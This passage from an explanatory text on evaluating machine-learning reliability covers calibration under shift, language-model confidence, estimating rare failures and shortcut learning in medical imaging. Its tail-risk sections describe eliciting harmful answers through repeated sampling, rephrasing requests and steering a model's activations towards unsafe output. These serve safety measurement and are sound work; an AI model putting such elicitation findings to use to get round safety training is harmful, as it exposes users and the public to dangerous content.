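Both methods learn a correction from past data, and the correction may not suit new data. Suppose the scan model is perfectly calibrated in a network where 5% of scans are urgent, and a specialist hospital where 10% are urgent starts using it. At the new hospital, about 35% of the scans that the model rates as 20% likely to be urgent will be urgent, even if urgent scans look the same in both places and non-urgent scans do too.

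Ovadia and colleagues measured how changed inputs affected several kinds of model. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two sets of test images. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they randomly replaced some of the input categories. They also tested ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks (ten in this study) trained separately on the same data. The table gives the median ECE over the changed test sets, in percentage points, and then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

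| Test data | Original network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unchanged images but much less well on heavily distorted ones, and it made calibration worse on the advertisement data. Ensembles did better on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The models are small by current standards and the distortions are artificial, so the figures may not carry over to newer systems. Still, good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because scans from a new scanner are not exchangeable with the old ones.

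### Three kinds of confidence in language models

An assessor can get a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or from a percentage it states when asked. Token probabilities require grey-box access, which many developers do not offer. They are also hard to interpret when a model can word the same answer in several ways.

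*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by asking each model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" made up 70% of the answers, the confidence in Paris was 70%. Base models were well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

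Their explanation is that a miscalibrated base model could predict text better by shifting some probability towards or away from its most probable answer, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It often cannot do so when it has to work the answer out first. Training with rewards for good answers has a different goal and need not preserve calibration. The researchers prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

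Stated confidence can still be informative after further training, including training on human preferences. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of preference-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. But in small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of answers came with near-maximum stated confidence, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence reduced overconfident mistakes without making its reasoning less accurate.

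More reasoning seems to improve the confidence estimates that models state. *ConfidenceBench* asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, because a model that reasons first can judge its answer before stating a percentage, whereas their measure is based on how the model's answers vary.

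Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but it bases this on two models with the same rounded Brier score, 0.103, and that score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper ranks as best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question.

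### Short answers and long tasks

On short tasks, the best recent models are close to calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

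Results are much worse on longer tasks. The table compares two studies of longer work with a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026).

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading values from charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Reading values from charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Coding, after reviewing the finished work | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
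| Coding, after reviewing the finished work | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Coding, after reviewing the finished work | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Open mathematical conjectures, before starting | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Sánchez also had agents search folders of financial documents for the answers to 41 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 83% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents and 79% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study is small, and some of its conclusions depend on how strictly the grader matched answers.

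*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the coding results, which cover 100 tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. When the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs, GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE fell from 42 to 30 points. A simple statistical correction, similar to temperature scaling, reduced it to 1 point.

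Despite that last figure, the corrected confidence was of little use. Before the correction, the reviewer gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This kind of correction changes the confidence values but not their order, so the corrected reviewer was close to a model that always outputs the base rate. An assessor who saw only the ECE would have thought the reviewer could identify bad work.

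Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about which open mathematical problems it could settle. They had the model list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's stated chances implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with proofs that a computer checked. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

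The model's ranking was still informative. When a problem it settled was paired with one it failed to settle, it had given the settled problem the higher chance 71% of the time. The 17 problems it rated at 75% or more included four of the nine it settled. Mathematicians could use these ratings to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. The gap between predicted and actual success is partly due to selection, because a list of problems that a model rates as solvable will tend to include those whose difficulty it underestimates.

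The GPT-5.6 results suggest that a model's calibration depends on the kind of task, so an assessor should not use a good result on short questions to calculate the remaining risk when an agent works alone for hours.

### What to ask for

An assessor should ask for calibration results for the version of the model that will be in service, measured on data that the developer did not use to choose the temperature or conformal cut-off. Four further checks matter for the scan model.

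- By subgroup: a separate reliability diagram for each age group, scanner and type of condition that matters.
- Under shift: results from a hospital, scanner or period that played no part in the adjustment. The Royal Statistical Society wants the UK government's guidance on its own use of AI to include calibration checks before deployment and continued monitoring for drift.
- At the decision threshold: the actual share of urgent scans just above and just below the cut-off, and among all the unflagged scans. The overall ECE can be tiny while these are badly wrong.
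- With error bars: the number of cases in each bin and a confidence interval for each accuracy. *VOLTA* mentions software that draws reliability diagrams this way.

Error bars can change the conclusion of a calibration test. If 90 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is also rarely zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a model gave 100 answers at 90% confidence and its true accuracy was 90%, its ECE would average about 2.4 percentage points by chance alone.

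Checking the unflagged scans requires the most cases because their stated risk is very small. Under a zero-failure plan, radiologists would have to read about 6,000 of these scans and find none urgent to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% are urgent.

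## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

Under the zero-failure rule, if the hospital network tightened its limit from 1% to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 urgent scans instead of 299, or a year and a half's supply. For aircraft, or for a chatbot with millions of users, the failure rates that matter are so low that waiting for failures to appear in a test is impractical.

### The limit of testing alone

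To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If an assessor knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without one is

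t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has the even odds mentioned earlier of running for the same length of time again without failure, but after 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving a million more is only about 0.1%. An assessor who can test for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours to the first failure has to more or less believe the claim before the test starts.

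The target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. By the 40th failure of one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

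In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered whether testing more copies of a system, or testing faster, would help reveal such rare failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. Observing that failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

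Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so a test can hardly go faster than that. If a system received one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 1.3 years. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

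Many learned models are closer to the second case, since a language model can answer millions of test prompts in parallel. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. It argues that the main doubts are then about the test harness (the software that simulates the system's surroundings) and the oracle (the grader). If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator never produces the dangerous situation, 3 billion simulated hours without a failure will not reduce that doubt.

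They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often given as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had set no such limit, and thought it would be absurd to apply one to every system. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the available evidence, and what people already know about similar systems.

### What driverless mileage can support

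In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

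Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had driven almost exactly that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
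| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is then about 0.029 such crashes per million miles, which is less than a seventh of the human rate, so chance cannot explain the difference.

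Many human crashes never reach the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for reported injuries, so the comparison may understate its advantage in the other two rows. But Waymo records a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the count of three could rise. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also found that Waymo crashed much less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

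The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, which the table combines with serious injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. That national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor standard for city driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

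These miles come from the service itself, so they could not have informed the decision to launch it, for which Waymo relies on a separate safety case. They also fall far short of what would be needed to show that a system meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would support a limit of only one failure in 3.6 million hours, which is nearly 300 times weaker than aviation's standard.

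### One in a million, a million times a day

If a chatbot answers a million queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will give an average of one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, on a given day and 99.9% over a week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example but treats the average of one a day as the chance of at least one. At a billion queries a day, the same model would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

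If a failure occurs once in a million answers, a test of 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. That rate is also five times lower than the lowest rate OpenAI could measure by replaying real conversations. Under the zero-failure rule, a developer would need 3 million answers without a failure to support a one-in-a-million limit. The developer could afford to generate that many but might struggle to grade them accurately.

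### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests send each prompt to the model once, even though its answers can vary between attempts. If a prompt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a single attempt will almost certainly look safe, but 10,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues tried this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without adding any wording to get around the models' safety training. They had each model give one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with normal randomness. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

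| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: single attempt | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small, openly released models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. Errors by the judge may also have inflated the figures. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model had refused every time.

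The right-hand column rises with the number of attempts, so it is not a failure rate. Repeated attempts matter when someone may deliberately keep asking. They also matter when the assessor wants to know how close an apparently safe prompt is to failing, which is the starting point for forecasting.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be to produce an unwanted behaviour. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if every answer in the test was safe, the prompts' elicitation probabilities may range from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The largest of these suggest how high the probability could be for prompts not yet tested.

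The method has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the kind of use in question and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

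In this hypothetical example, an assessor has tested 1,000 prompts, and the line passes exactly through the first two rows.

| How rare the prompt is | Its chance of producing a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

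The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third when prompts become ten times rarer. Assuming the same reduction at each further tenfold step, the forecast probabilities are 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and then 10⁻¹·⁷⁸.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, which makes the line in step 3 approximately straight.

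The method was tested on Anthropic models that are now old, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, it forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

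Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate quickly from the model's word probabilities. This method requires grey-box access and leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

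The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten. When they forecast how often prompts would exceed a set danger level that no test prompt had reached, the line was off by an average factor of about 6 or 7, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. An assessor can check the shape over a range that is practical to test, for example by forecasting from 1,000 prompts to 50,000 and then running the 50,000. The researchers checked it only up to deployments about 1,000 times larger than the test, so forecasts for larger deployments assume that the line stays straight.

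Even a line that fits well can miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose each user sends one message, and one user in 50,000 sends a harmful request in a language that the safety training did not cover. If the model answers half of these requests, it gives one such harmful answer per 100,000 messages, or ten a day at a million messages a day. A test of 1,000 messages has only a 2% chance of including any of these requests. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from other users and contain no sign of the problem. The method also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption.

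### Sampling from a less safe copy

Estimating each prompt's elicitation probability takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make a copy of the model less safe, collect harmful answers from the copy, then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each of those answers.

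If the copy produces k answers, the estimate for the original model is

(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers x,

where p(x) is the probability that the original gives exactly that answer and q(x) is the probability that the copy does. For example, let 250 of 500 answers from the copy be harmful, and let each be 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. Each then has a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Had the assessor taken 500 answers from the original instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones at all.

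Angell and colleagues build the copy as follows:

1. They run the model on sets of safe and unsafe examples, record its activations, and subtract the average for one set from the average for the other. The result is a direction inside the network that is associated with unsafe answers.
2. They add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is writing, which makes harmful answers more common.
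3. To keep the copy close to the original, they mix its word probabilities with the original's, or use the copy for only the first few words and let the original finish.
4. They choose the strength of the push, the amount of mixing and the switching point on a tenth of the prompts, looking for the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

The last step matters because a stronger push produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would hardly ever give. A few answers with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

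With 1,000 answers per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the paper's experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison works only for failures likely enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary samples, which means a probability of about one in 10,000 or higher. The researchers left out prompts for which those samples contained no harmful answer. They report some probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, but ordinary sampling could not confirm figures that small.

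The estimates also depend heavily on wording, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from a request in general. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million. For the worst rephrasing, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%.

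They then used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled some in the first. Predicting the worst case for requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate when the copy rarely or never produces some of the original model's failures. For example, a model might openly help with a harmful request once in 100,000 answers and give subtly dangerous advice once in 10,000. If the copy often helps openly but gives subtly dangerous advice as rarely as the original, 500 of its answers will probably include none of that advice. The estimated failure rate will then be about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 11 in 100,000. The error bars may be misleadingly narrow,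 because they come only from the failures that the copy produced. Mixing in the original model guarantees a correct estimate only if the number of samples is unlimited, so an estimate from 500 can still be wrong.

A high estimate is more useful to an assessor than a low one because it comes with harmful answers that people can read and check. A low estimate may mean that the model is safe, or that the copy never produced the failure that matters. The method also needs white-box access, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

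### Calculating from the network's structure

Sampling methods still have to find at least one failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask whether the network's internals could be used to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody can find. They give the analogy of a program that scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that produces a particular code may be practically impossible, but if all codes are about equally likely, the probability of that code is easy to calculate.

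Their test problem was much simpler than estimating how often a model gives harmful advice. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words, to language models with one, two or four layers. They then estimated how often a chosen word would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured these with about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each estimation method to the computation needed for about 65,000.

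One method records the list of numbers inside the network just before it chooses a word. It splits each list into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 recordings give over 4 billion artificial ones. The share of these that would produce the target word is the estimate of that word's probability. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that made the target word more likely.

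*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined how these methods fail on the same problem. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero, which an assessor could easily mistake for safety. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words, because the two parts are not really independent.

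Their own method treats a rare event as a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be nine successive one-in-ten events. It starts with a set of internal states and scores each by how close the chosen word is to being the top prediction. It discards the low scorers, makes slightly altered copies of the others, and repeats this with a higher cutoff each time until the word is the top prediction. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the probability.

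These estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but they varied more from word to word. Under a scoring rule that penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. When the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily, as would be appropriate for a dangerous failure, recombination scored better because it tended to overestimate.

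The shape of the tail also affected the new method's accuracy. The method has to assume a distribution for the internal states, and Parulekar and Liu used one in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. With a bell curve, the typical error score during tuning was about five times higher. Even with the better distribution, some estimates were far too low because the assumed tail did not match the real one.

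Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate an MLP's average output without running it on samples. An MLP is a plain layered network, like the digit classifier. They start from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate the averages of the values in the first layer, how those values vary together, and some finer features of their distribution. They then use each layer's summaries to calculate the next layer's, until they reach the output.

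Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with 256 units per layer, using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples. The error was under 30% even when the probability was about one in 570,000, so low that 5,695 samples would almost always include no such output. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. The accuracy guarantees do not extend to trained networks, whose weights contain structure that the calculation does not account for. Wu and colleagues think that extending the guarantees may require access to the training history.

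The calculation also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs. People can write one for random numbers or the rules of a board game, but not for the head scans a hospital will receive next year.

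## Faults that passed testing and appeared in use

A fault can escape a test without being rare. Suppose 90% of the hospital network's urgent scans come from one trauma centre, whose scanner prints a small label in the corner of each image, and the scan model has learned to treat the label as a sign of urgency. It misses 0.1% of urgent scans with the label and 2% of those without it, or 0.29% overall, so it has an 87% chance of passing the 913-scan plan. If the trauma centre then replaces its scanner and the label disappears, the miss rate rises to 2%, twice the limit. The test's bound was correct for the scans the network had at the time. But the test would have included only about 91 urgent scans without the label, and the model would have missed about two of them, too few to attract attention.

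Researchers call a cue like this label a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not everywhere. A model can also pass a sound test and then fail because of underspecification. Training can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently on new inputs. Finally, a model can cause harm through a property that the test never measured.

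### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The medical studies below mostly report AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

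Pneumonia was much more common at one training hospital than the other, appearing in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, since one trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. The metal markers that technicians place in the image to show left and right were a strong cue, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

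To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
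| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the ordinary test, but its results in Indiana did not improve and may have worsened. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

An assessor could have found this fault without any data from Indiana by splitting the existing test results by hospital. The original network's AUC was 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's. However, an assessor can split results only by something that somebody recorded. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).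 The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

### Changing the cue and watching the output

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt networks of this kind. The training data combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also performed worse on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative X-rays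 all came from one region.

The researchers then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. These maps require gradients, and therefore white-box access, but the researchers confirmed what they found with a perturbation test, which needs only inputs and outputs. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a COVID-negative one. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the COVID-negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much for the COVID-positive image, and only four raised them as much for the COVID-negative image.

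The hospital network could do the same by pasting the trauma centre's label onto scans from elsewhere, or by blanking it out. These tests take little work because the correct diagnosis stays the same, so nobody has to diagnose new patients. The hard part is thinking of which cue to test. An assessor with no access to the model's internals could start with visible differences between sources, such as text, borders, markers and the patient's position.

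Testers can also look for shortcuts in the data before testing any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect a single cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It finds only the shortcuts that somebody has built a detector for.

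Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that, on X-rays from new hospitals, networks could recognise the patient's sex and how the technician had positioned the machine. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use it and still do well on the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A network that detects the drain would score well at almost any hospital, but it would miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no drain yet. Any hospital could check for this by using its own records to count misses among untreated patients.

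### Equal scores, different models

Training starts from arbitrary values, so repeating it on the same data produces a different model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave differently on other data, and the developer cannot use the ordinary test to choose between them.

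In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then ran stress tests, which probe one kind of behaviour with specially chosen inputs. Some tests used heavily distorted images, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
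|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's score on the ordinary test also did not predict its scores on the distorted images well, so picking the best copy by that test would not have helped.

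The researchers found the same pattern in medical models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence is weaker for ten copies of a skin-disease classifier. Their accuracy varied more than expected by chance on one of the four skin types analysed (p = 0.03), but testing four groups could easily produce one such result by chance.

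Another example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The timing of blood tests partly reflects how worried the staff are, so a model can use it as a shortcut. The researchers trained 15 versions, which all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the ordinary test. When they shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not needed to diagnose the injury, the scores fell and spread out. Two versions that differed only in their random numbers changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the developers could apparently remove this cue without losing accuracy.

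Even if the developer of a medical scan model retrains it with the same code and data and gets the same miss rate, a hospital network using the model still has to repeat its checks on unfamiliar scanners.

Testing several retrained copies can also help explain a failure. Suppose ten copies all miss about 0.3% of the network's own urgent scans. If all ten miss about 5% on a new scanner, the cause is probably in the training data, and another copy is unlikely to be better. If their miss rates range from 0.5% to 5%, the training data do not determine how the model handles that scanner. The developer can then add suitable scans to the training data, or choose a copy that does well and have the network retest it on fresh scans.

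An outside assessor can run the stress tests with black-box access, but usually only the developer can supply the retrained copies. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that DeGrave and Janizek had to build and audit hundreds of models to allow for this randomness. That is practical for an X-ray classifier but not for a large language model. Retraining only the last stage takes less compute, but D'Amour and colleagues found that differences also arise in earlier training. They trained five copies of BERT, an older language model with 340 million parameters, then adapted each one 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, but their scores on stress tests varied much more, and some of that variation depended on which of the five copies they came from. Scores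 on most of the stress tests were only weakly correlated with each other, so passing one was little evidence of passing another.

### A sepsis alert measured against the wrong event

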